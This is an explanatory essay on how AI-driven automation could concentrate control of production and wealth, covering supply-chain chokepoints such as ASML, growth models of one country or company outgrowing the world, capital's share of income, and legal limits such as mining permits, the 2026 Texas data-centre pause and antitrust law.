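In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht advises advanced economies other than the United States and China to find a sector on which the practical effects of AI progress depend, and to build their economic and foreign policy around it. He explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a model can propose a better robot part, but someone has to make it, test it and send back the results. He thinks a factory that can do this well may be almost as hard to build as the AI.

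He also guesses that building a leading AI model together would cost these countries $500 billion over four years and take about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips. The United States could block the sale of those chips. The coalition could respond by threatening to limit supplies of Dutch lithography machines, or of memory chips and equipment from South Korea and Japan. But Leicht thinks the United States has more leverage in the long run, because it could cut off a country that relied on its AI with much less harm to itself than the country could inflict in return.

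Experience so far gives mixed support to the idea that chokepoints protect the countries that have them. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj argues that ASML may have led to the Dutch being pushed around more, because most export controls on its machines came from American pressure to hold back China. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which examines the American and Dutch negotiations of 2022 to 2024 over ASML's older machines, says that nobody had tested how much leverage such countries have. A small country with one essential product may depend on a larger country for defence, energy and much else.

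A chokepoint supplier's leverage, like that of the last human specialists, doesn't necessarily help the public. If ASML forced an owner of automated production to hand over half the gains, the money would go to ASML's shareholders and staff, and to the governments that tax them.

### Buying a supplier or going round it

An owner could deal with a chokepoint by buying the company that controls it, and the price would be lowest before shareholders understood how valuable the company was about to become. Leicht warns that a foreign investor might offer a few billion dollars for a factory that its owners had valued at a few hundred million, and that they would probably accept. He wants governments to screen such sales, and mentions Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus as a possible buyer. ASML is harder to buy because an independent foundation has an option on special shares that would let it block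 a hostile bid, and the Dutch government can review takeovers of companies with sensitive technology.

Writers on AI disagree about whether a company with far better AI than anyone else could do without ASML. Some expect it could within months, by hiring ASML's engineers, stealing designs or paying ASML's suppliers to work for it instead, and using its AI to fill in whatever was missing. Others reply that much of the important knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that ASML built up its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, which those suppliers could not quickly reproduce.

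The terms ASML would accept depend heavily on how long the AI company can keep its lead. If a second company will have equally good AI in six months, ASML can refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one. If the leader can keep everyone else behind for ten years, by sabotage for example, waiting would be ruinous and ASML would probably accept much less.

China's attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is the best available evidence on how long this takes without such AI. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year, after about six years of work. The prototype could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck*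 also casts doubt on whether countries such as Japan, South Korea or India could build a rival supply chain alone. A private group would have much less money and territory than any of these countries, so it would need its AI to make up the difference.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might not need to control every chokepoint if it grew so large that nobody could resist it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

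This would not happen if both economies grew at the same constant rate, because the ratio between them would never change. But Davidson expects growth to keep accelerating after full automation, because an economy could use its output to make more machine workers, which would produce more output. He illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

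Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is initial output, t is time, and k determines how strongly size increases growth. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output, everyone else together has 40, and k is 1/600. At first, the leader grows by 10 percent a year and the others by 6.7 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
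| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so it must stop being accurate before then. The argument only requires growth to accelerate for long enough to make the leader dominant. Binder's self-reproduction rate stays constant unless technology or production methods change, so copying the same machines would not produce that acceleration.

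Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the rest traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. Davidson concludes that the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that level, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America's to about 70 percent. (The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America 73 percent.) America and its allies together already produce more than half.

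Davidson gives less weight to the objection that no country is self-sufficient. If the United States had more than half of world output and stopped trading, everyone's output might fall by two-thirds, but the US share would be the same. It could also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get better terms. When economies are doubling every year or faster, a temporary loss might seem worth accepting for permanent dominance.

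That reply assumes that both sides would lose about equally. A leader with more than half of world output could still fall behind if the other side controls supplies the leader depends on. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else produces 40. If the leader lost its only source of lithography machines and magnets, its output might fall by two-thirds to 20, while the others lost a quarter and still produced 30. Under Davidson's formula, the others, now the larger economy, would then outgrow it.

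Davidson does find one objection strong, which is diffusion, the spread of technology from its first holder to others. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When a company sells access to an AI, customers can use its answers to help train a competing model. Keeping out spies and hackers is difficult, and it is probably impossible to keep every robot away from foreign engineers who want to take one apart.

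Ordinary business would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build advanced robots. American companies would compete for such deals, and the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He can imagine a group of allies making such an effort against authoritarian rivals, or a small group making one after seizing power in a coup.

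His last objection is that the winners might then turn on one another. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only among themselves. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, until two people were left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51. Davidson doubts that this fear would always keep such a group from forming, because a shared ideology could hold it together and a national government could prevent part of its country from breaking away. A few private owners would have more to fear from one another, unless they stayed under a government or built their machines to obey only joint decisions.

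### One company against the world

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world has before a competitor caught up. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy half of it even by spending $1 trillion a year.

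Davidson supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before it loses its monopoly. Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, so its capital would have to double about once a month. He would bet against growth that fast if AI had only just reached human ability, when he expects physical capital to double in about a year. He later added that the company's AI might already have improved itself far beyond that level, which makes very fast doubling more plausible.

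At Binder's slower main estimate of 1.2 years per doubling, the company would need about ten years even if nobody else built anything. The table shows how much longer it would take if the rest of the world also grew.

| Rest of the world's capital | Time for the company to match it |
|---|---|
| Stays at $400 trillion | 10.4 years |
| Grows by 3 percent a year | 10.9 years |
| Doubles every 2.4 years | 20.7 years |
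| Doubles every 1.2 years | Never |

Ordinary economic growth elsewhere makes little difference, but if rivals get equally good machines, the company never catches up. Starting with $100 billion instead of $1 trillion would add about four years to the first case. Throughout, the company would also have to keep governments from intervening, including its own, which could see its growing industry as a military threat.

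Davidson thinks the scenario is plausible but unlikely. He notes that a company would have one advantage over a country, because its managers could more easily refuse any sale that helped a competitor.

A group could do without workers and suppliers long before it owned half of the world's capital. A few thousand people with a complete industrial system worth $1 trillion could live very well even if the rest of the world had 400 times as much wealth. But their independence would be less secure than dominance, because it would depend on other people's tolerance. A much larger economy could outbid or overpower them.

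### When an early lead lasts

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models competition between a leading bloc of countries and a following one. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. Copying and other forces counteract this by closing the gaps.

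A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a lead can grow even while followers keep copying. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead in both the quality and the use of AI, and copying removes a fifth of each gap every year. If each gap also adds a tenth of its size to the other, both lose 2 points and gain 1, so they shrink to 9. If each adds three-tenths instead, both gain 3, so they widen to 11 and keep widening. The followers copy equally fast in both cases, so the difference comes from how strongly the leader's advantages reinforce each other.

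Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions. In some, the blocs converged, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Rapidly self-improving AI was enough to produce a lasting lead but was not necessary, because reinvested income and experience could also produce one. Followers did much better if they acted while the gap was small, and could do little once self-improving AI had made it large.

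This makes the diffusion of technology less reassuring, since it may still spread too slowly. But both blocs in the model make the same single good, so neither can refuse to sell the other an essential part. The model therefore leaves out the main source of leverage for a smaller economy that has a supplier like ASML. It also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and that its owners can deploy it reliably.

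### Whether rivals can keep up in AI

A small group would find it easier to stay ahead of rivals if AI were a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, because models are expensive to train and cheap to use. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) write in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain already have one dominant firm or only a few firms.

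Goldstein and Salib (2026), however, argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the models themselves are expensive to develop first but cheap to match later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a better one. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also left out research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later.

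Goldstein and Salib also argue that several companies can afford to compete if the market is large enough relative to training costs, for example if $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in more than $10 billion of revenue. They reject the argument that popular products will lead to monopoly by collecting more user data and so improving faster. AI companies, they say, now improve their models mainly by setting them problems with checkable answers, and user data matters little for this.

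Leicht doubts that followers will stay close to the leaders. He says followers have kept up partly by copying what the leaders released, which becomes harder if leaders keep their best systems private. The leaders also have more computing power and can use their own AI to improve the next version. Governments can also interrupt access to AI models. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

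In a slow transition, a follower six months behind is a serious competitor. But if the number of machines doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as many machines as that follower. Goldstein and Salib's evidence comes from a market where companies sell AI to the public and rivals can study it, so it applies less to an owner who keeps her AI private and uses it to build factories.

Competition between AI companies could also move the profits elsewhere without spreading them widely. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each have $10 trillion of revenue but keep only 1 percent of it as profit. They concede that a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as ASML or TSMC, might take the gains instead. Cheap AI would strengthen such companies, because many more buyers would want the parts that only they could make.

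### How far one group has come

Elon Musk's companies are among the closest today to being a single group that makes its own chips, energy, robots and computing. Tesla makes cars, batteries and robots. SpaceX makes rockets and satellites, and in February 2026 it bought xAI, which develops AI models and runs very large data centres. The table summarises company reports and news coverage about the group.

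| Area | What the companies do themselves | What they still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tesla designs chips for its cars and robots | Manufacturing from Samsung and TSMC, and Nvidia processors |
| Energy | Tesla builds large batteries and has opened a lithium refinery in Texas | Many battery cells, gas turbines, fuel and grid electricity |
| Robots | Tesla designs Optimus and its software | Magnets, raw materials and many components |
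| Computing | xAI builds and runs data centres | Processors, memory and networking equipment |

The right-hand column includes both chokepoints described above. According to Tesla's annual reports, its products contain thousands of parts from hundreds of suppliers, some of which are the only source of what they provide. Tesla also employs more than 100,000 people, and investors other than Musk own most of its shares. In January 2026, Musk said that Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

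Elon Musk's group of companies is trying to make more of what it uses. Tesla agreed in 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips that Samsung will make in Texas, but Musk told investors in January 2026 that outside suppliers would not be able to meet Tesla's needs in three or four years. In March he announced plans for Terafab, a chip plant in Austin that would serve both Tesla and SpaceX. The plant would reduce the group's dependence on Samsung and TSMC, but it would need lithography machines from ASML to make the most advanced chips.

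## How control of production becomes concentrated wealth

Workers today receive most of the income from production, rather than the owners of capital. A small group that controlled production would receive nearly all income only if capital came to earn almost all of it and the group owned most of the capital. Either condition could be met without the other.

### How easily machines replace people

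The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labour. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is 0.5.

The elasticity determines what happens to the capital share as an economy builds more machines. Take an economy with $100 of income, of which $33 goes to capital and $67 to workers, and multiply its capital per worker by 100 without changing anything else. In the standard model, the ratio of capital's income to workers' income changes by a factor of

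100^(1 − 1/σ)

where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the factor is 1/100, so the ratio falls from 1:2 to 1:200. At an elasticity of 2 the factor is 10, and the ratio rises to 5:1.

| Elasticity | Total income | Capital's income | Workers' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $149 | less than $1 | $149 | 0.5% |
| 1 | $464 | $155 | $309 | 33% |
| 2 | $1,600 | $1,333 | $267 | 83% |
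| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | $3,400 | $3,333 | $67 | 98% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn 98 percent less from it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* compares them to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before, and everyone who drinks it benefits.

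At an elasticity of substitution of 2 between machines and labor, 83 percent of income goes to capital. Workers fall behind the owners but still earn four times as much as they did at the start. They gain nothing from the extra machines only if machines and labor are perfect substitutes.

Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review in which Knoblach and colleagues collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labour. If machines could already do the same work as people, we would expect inventors to focus on improving the machines, because in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent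 robots, making the robots 1 percent better would add ten times as much output as making the workers 1 percent better.

The economist Thomas Piketty took the opposite view in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He argued that capital replaces labour easily enough for the rich to take a growing share of income simply by saving, unless something like a major war interrupts them. He pointed out that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income also dipped in those years. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were below 1, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel find this unconvincing, partly because both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time.

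They nevertheless expect Piketty to be right about the future. Extra hammers lose value today because there are only so many people to swing them. A robot that can do any job doesn't need a worker, so the next one can be almost as useful as the last. The 2,419 estimates can't show whether this will happen, because they all come from economies in which machines needed people.

Trammell and Korinek add that full automation does not require cheap robots. If a robot could do every job at a fixed price and wages kept rising, the robot would eventually become cheaper than workers, though this could take a long time. If the robot cost $2 million a year to run and wages started at $60,000 and grew by 2 percent a year, employers would not switch for 177 years.

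Nothing on sale today comes from a fully automated supply chain. For American computers and electronics, the share of the price that goes to capital along the whole supply chain has stayed at around 50 percent. Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discussed this measure in an interview with Patel.

### From a high capital share to a few owners

Wealth is already much less equal than income. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

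Trammell and Patel expect a still larger gap, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house does nothing to help make robots or energy, and little of its price is for land that a robot factory could use. For the price of the median American house, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and in 2023 American households owned publicly traded shares in these proportions:

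| Households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54% |
| Next 9 percent | 39% |
| Next 40 percent | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

These differences could then widen, because rich people tend to save a larger share of their income. Suppose a group of owners starts with 10 percent of all capital, every investment returns 50 percent a year, and nobody earns wages. If the owners reinvest 90 percent of their income and everyone else reinvests half, the owners' capital grows by 45 percent a year and everyone else's by 25 percent. In the last column of the table, the owners also find better investments, which return 60 percent.

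| Year | Owners' share if they only save more | Owners' share if they also earn 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 33% | 47% |
| 20 | 68% | 88% |
| 30 | 91% | 98% |

A return of 50 percent is close to what Binder's growth calculations imply for an automated economy without fossil fuels. With a return of 5 percent and the same saving habits, the owners would have only 17 percent of the capital after 30 years, so much of the concentration comes from fast growth. Fast growth also makes the others rich, but only those who start with some capital. At 50 percent, their capital and the amount they can spend each year grow about 800-fold in 30 years, while their share of total capital falls from 90 percent to 9.

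Large investors have often earned better returns than small ones. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments outperformed smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he thought this was because they could hire better managers and access more kinds of investment. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so ordinary savers can't buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in recent data. Trammell and Patel link the rise to secret technology, whose value outsiders find hard to judge. They also point out that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to pay for a stock-market listing to reach everyone else's savings.

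Trammell was less worried about this in the interview with Patel. He noted that privately held firms still make up well under a fifth of the total value of all but very small companies, and he expected the leading AI companies to go public before long. He also guessed that small investors would find it easier over time to own a share of the whole economy. These points weaken the last column of the table but not the middle one, which depends only on saving.

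Fortunes today often shrink because heirs spend them, and new companies create new fortunes for founders who were not rich before. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to weaken both checks. If AI systems founded the companies, the profits would go to the owners of those systems. A family that lost its fortune could not earn another by working, so owners would have a strong reason to put their money in trusts that heirs can't spend quickly. Charitable foundations could grow as fast as the owners' wealth in the example. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, so a foundation that earned 50 percent and spent the minimum would grow by 45 percent.

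This process takes decades, and it starts from a large class of owners. The richest 1 percent of American households number more than a million. For a few thousand people to own nearly everything much sooner, they would have to own the technology itself and keep others from buying into it or copying it. They would not necessarily be the people who invented it. Trammell and Patel observe that most of the gains from railways went to people who could now ship goods cheaply, not to the railways' engineers or owners.

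### Whether workers' share would reach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that automation could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100 percent. For that to happen, machines would have to become perfect substitutes for people, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour without limit. An elasticity of substitution above 1 is not enough to sustain that growth, because investors stop building machines once the return falls below what they require.

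Investors in AI hardware may require a high return. Albrecht suggests that savers want 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting to spend their money. They also have to make up for the hardware's falling value, and he thinks a loss of 30 percent a year is plausible, mainly because each year's model makes the previous one obsolete. The two add up to at least 33 percent a year. Fast progress therefore makes it more expensive to own the machines that replace workers, even as it makes replacing workers easier.

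Suppose the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2 and investors require a 33 percent return. As investors add machines, the return on another one falls, but never below 25 percent. They stop when it reaches 33 percent, and the capital share settles at 25/33, or 76 percent. If the floor were 40 percent, they would never stop, and the workers' share would keep shrinking towards zero.

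Binder's estimates suggest that returns could meet Albrecht's condition at first, since even the slower economies in those estimates grow by 45 percent a year or more after replacing worn-out equipment. But Binder did not count obsolescence, and he assumed that every industry could keep expanding in proportion. Albrecht's condition has to hold no matter how much capital exists, including when good land or ore runs short. A final capital share of 76 percent would still be about double today's, but it would leave workers with some bargaining power because owners would continue to need some of their work.

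Workers can also earn more while their share of income disappears. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines and people are close but imperfect substitutes, wages rise quickly because abundant machines make the remaining human work more valuable. If they are perfect substitutes, wages stop rising but do not fall, as in the last row of the elasticity table.

Scarce land makes the outlook for wages worse. With perfect substitutes and a fixed amount of land, ever better machines compete with people for the use of it, and wages fall towards zero. With imperfect substitutes, the result depends on how much of total income goes to natural resources. If technical progress improves only machines, wages keep rising as long as

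σ < 1 / (resource share)

Resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, so wages would rise at any elasticity below 20. If resources earned 10 percent, the limit would be 10. Both limits are far above any elasticity in the historical record, but the elasticity might exceed them if robots could do everything a person can.

Trammell develops the case for rising wages in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*. He notes that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can make 100 chairs or teach 20 music lessons in a day, while a person can make one chair or teach one lesson. Each lesson the robot teaches means five fewer chairs, so a person can charge up to five chairs for a lesson, even though the robot is better at both jobs. Trammell still thinks wages could fall to zero, because comparative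 advantage guarantees only that people gain from trade, not that five chairs will buy enough food.

### Services that people want from people

Some work might keep its value because a human does it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas calls such work the relational sector and expects it to absorb workers, as factories and offices once absorbed people who left farming. For example, software might do a doctor's paperwork and identify the disease, while patients still pay to hear the diagnosis from a person.

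Imas described an experiment on this in the interview with Patel. People bid real money for an art print, and they bid much more if they thought a person had made it and no other copy existed. When he told bidders there would be 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while that of the AI-made print did not change. He concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. This was one experiment with one kind of product, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell how many jobs are like this.

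Trammell replied with the example of an economist in Mongolia in 1400. This economist might have foreseen that machines could provide all the transport, yogurt and tents anyone could want, and predicted that people would then spend most of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny part of what they spend.

Concentrated ownership is another problem for Imas's argument, because owners who reinvest most of their income hire few performers or nurses. In the saving example, consumption takes only about 14 percent of income from capital after 30 years. Even if everyone spent half of that on human services, it would be only about 7 percent of income from capital. In a vastly larger economy, that could still pay excellent wages, but most of the wages might go to a few people, because a small group of owners would need relatively few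 workers.

Falling prices would help people who have some income, whether or not they work, but not people who have none. Suppose a retired woman spends $10,000 a year on manufactured goods and $10,000 on rent. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 90 percent, she saves $9,000 a year. But if robot builders also bid up the price of land until her rent doubles, she needs $21,000 a year and is worse off than before.

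### Do owners need customers?

A popular objection is that the owners would ruin themselves, because people without wages can't buy what the machines make. *The AI Layoff Trap* uses a model to show that this is true of firms that sell to the public, such as soap companies.

Owners as a group don't need the public as customers. Money that the public doesn't spend on soap has gone to somebody else, who can buy a yacht or a robot with it. *The benevolence of the butcher*, in a reply to readers, gives the example of an owner whose robots produce a good called A. If he paid taxes to fund a basic income and people gave the money back to him in exchange for A, he would end up with the same money and less A. If he traded A to other owners instead, he would get B, C and D in return.

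Total output could still fall, but Imas finds that this would require income to move to people who had reached a hard limit on what they wished to consume and who also refused to invest. He considers this combination very unlikely, because capable robots would give investors every reason to build more of them. Factories would change what they made, though, and during the change owners of supermarkets and soap factories could lose heavily to owners of mines and machine-tool plants. Supermarket and soap-factory owners therefore have a selfish reason to support the public's income, at least until they can convert their factories.

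### Ten thousand owners who trade only with one another

The 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* would trade their machines' output with one another and sell nothing to anyone else. Their share of the world's wealth would be hard to estimate, because wealth is a sum of prices and most of their goods would never reach an outside buyer.

The owners could value their output at the prices they charge one another, but these prices would reflect the wishes of 10,000 people with plenty of everything. Another truckload of wheat might be worth almost nothing to them, while a hungry town would give all it had for it. Statisticians could instead estimate what outsiders would pay, as they already estimate the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. A 300-metre statue of its owner would then be valued at little more than its scrap metal, because outsiders would have little other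 use for it.

A group that produces 99 percent of the world's value might have taken over the farms and mines that used to supply everyone else, or it might have filled an empty desert with robots and statues while life elsewhere went on as before. How much the owners have matters less to people outside the group than what those people can still get. Quantities of energy, land and steel measure this better than dollars do, because they show how much of something useful the group has taken and how many people its machines could supply.

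### Why everyone else might not carry on as before

If 10,000 people withdrew from the world economy, the remaining population of about 8 billion would have the same skills and needs as before, and could trade with each other without having to be useful to the 10,000. A baker could still sell bread to a teacher, whose pupils could still become electricians.

Cheap robot-made goods would not necessarily destroy trade among people outside the owning group. A tailor loses her customers if they can buy shirts from the owners for a penny, but they can do so only if they have something the owners want in return. She keeps her trade if outsiders have nothing to offer, but loses business once some of her neighbours can sell the owners something, such as copper or a sunny valley, and buy shirts with the proceeds.

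The remaining economy could also have lost its equipment, if the owners had bought up factories and dismissed the staff before they withdrew. People could rebuild those factories in time, but they could not build more land or copper ore. Suppose natural resources earn a tenth of income, more than twice their share today. If the elasticity between resources and everything else is 1, a case that economists call Cobb-Douglas, output is

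Y = R^0.1 × Z^0.9

where R is the amount of resources and Z is labour and equipment combined. Losing half the resources multiplies output by 0.5^0.1, or 0.93. The right-hand column shows the losses if resources are harder to replace.

| Resources lost | Fall in output at elasticity 1 | Fall in output at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 9% |
| 90% | 21% | 47% |
| 99% | 37% | 91% |

At an elasticity of 1, people could lose 99 percent of their resources and still produce 63 percent as much as before, because they would recycle metal, farm more intensively and insulate their homes. Output would then fall further, since poorer people replace fewer machines. If equipment earns a third of income and shrinks in line with output, the loss of output eventually grows from 37 to 50 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same loss of resources would destroy the economy. Trammell and Korinek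 report that estimates of the elasticity for energy are often well below 1 over short periods but rise considerably when people have longer to adjust. Losing access to fuel over a single winter would therefore do far more harm than losing it gradually over 40 years.

These averages also leave out people's need for a minimum of food and warmth. If a country's farms grow twice as much food as its people need, and it then loses 60 percent of its farmland, the Cobb-Douglas formula puts the fall in output at 9 percent. But if yields per acre stay the same, the country can feed only four-fifths of its people. It could still produce plenty of haircuts and software, but these can't replace food, and the price of food would rise until the poorest went without.

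Much depends on whether the owners pay for what they take. Suppose outsiders have $100 of income, $10 from resources and $90 from work and equipment, and some of them sell half of all resources to the owners each year. With fewer resources left, the price of each unit nearly doubles. If the owners pay that price, the outsiders' incomes change as follows:

| Source of outsiders' income | Before | After |
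|---|---|---|
| Work and equipment | $90.00 | $84.00 |
| Resources they keep using | $10.00 | $9.30 |
| Resources sold to the owners | none | $9.30 |
| Total | $100.00 | $102.60 |

The outsiders as a group are slightly richer, even though they produce 7 percent less. All of the gain goes to outsiders who own resources, whose income rises from $10 to $18.60. The other outsiders lose $6 and pay more for anything that uses land or energy. A farmer with good land could profit greatly from the owners' arrival while his tenants went hungry. If the owners seized the resources instead, the outsiders would receive no payment. *The benevolence of the butcher* predicts something like this and compares the outsiders to Native Americans.

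How soon the owners' economy would need the outsiders' land depends on how fast its machines multiplied. The Earth receives more than 5,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use today, which is only a little more than 12 doublings of today's use. An automated economy that began with today's energy use and doubled it every year would need all of that sunlight, including what falls on crops, in just over 12 years, or in about 25 if it doubled every two years. Starting at a thousandth of today's use would add only ten doublings. The owners could slow down or build in space. If they did neither, outsiders would keep their fields only as long as they refused to sell them and somebody could stop the owners from taking them.

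## Legal and political limits on control of land, energy and force

In most countries, the state would be responsible for stopping owners from taking other people's fields. It also protects the owners' own property. If somebody else starts digging at a copper mine, for example, the holder of the deed can call on courts and police. Ownership of mines, power plants and factories is a legal claim that someone must enforce, so the people who enforce it can attach conditions to their help or withdraw it.

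The fifth premise of the argument for concern is that existing institutions would not make up for the leverage people lose when production no longer depends on them. We can test this by asking what each legal limit relies on and whether the owners could replace it. An owner with her own power plant could largely ignore a threat to cut off her electricity, but not a threat to send officers to shut the plant, unless she also had machines that could keep them out.

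### Minerals and building permits

In most countries the state owns the minerals underground, so a company that buys a hillside still needs a licence to mine it. The United States is unusual in letting many private landowners own the minerals under their land. A mining ministry can refuse a licence, charge a royalty, or cancel the licence if the company breaks its terms. Local councils and environmental agencies have similar power over smelters and factories through building and pollution permits.

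Panama used its power over minerals to close one of the world's largest copper mines. The Canadian company First Quantum ran the mine, Cobre Panamá, which produced more than 1 percent of the world's copper. A new contract between the company and the government set off mass protests in October 2023. Protesters in small boats kept coal from reaching the mine's power station, which forced the company to cut production. In November the Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional, and the government then ordered the mine to close.

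The boats that blocked coal deliveries would not have threatened a fully automated mine running on solar power. The court's ruling would still have mattered, because the owner could not make the ore elsewhere and the Panamanian government could send people to close the site.

A state can lose the leverage that mining permits give it if its officials take bribes, or if several countries have the same ore and compete to attract the owner of the machines. It also has most of this leverage before the machines arrive, because refusing a proposed mine is much easier than removing a working one.

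### How Texas paused its data centres

In 2026, Texas used two kinds of permission to slow the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. The first was permission to connect to the electricity grid. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which manages the main grid, to audit data centres waiting to connect. That same day, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It also paused its first joint study of large power users seeking to connect.

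Companies had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects with a total demand of 474 gigawatts, over five times Texas's record peak demand. Many of the projects would probably never have gone ahead, but the serious ones needed ERCOT's approval, so the pause worked immediately.

The August pause did not apply to sites that generated their own power, so a company could avoid it by building a power station, as an owner of automated production would do anyway. Abbott narrowed this gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency regulates air pollution, so a data centre with gas turbines needs its approval even if it never connects to the grid.

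ERCOT also sent 461 data centres a survey of roughly 130 questions. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that the survey asked who owned them and how much of their own power they could supply, and that ERCOT would keep each company's answers confidential. Regulators could therefore learn which companies were becoming independent of the grid, but voters would see only general findings.

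On 13 November, the governor's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause.

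Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027. She had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

One governor held up hundreds of projects within a day, but his office could also restart the permits before anyone outside it had seen the audit. The grid pause relied on companies needing public electricity, and an owner with enough generators can do without it. Because the permit pause relied on the state's control of its territory, an owner could escape it only by moving elsewhere or resisting the officials who came to enforce it.

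### Antitrust and merger control

American antitrust law allows a company to be large. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids it to gain or keep a monopoly by excluding competitors, and the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids takeovers that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce both laws, and companies must notify these agencies before large takeovers.

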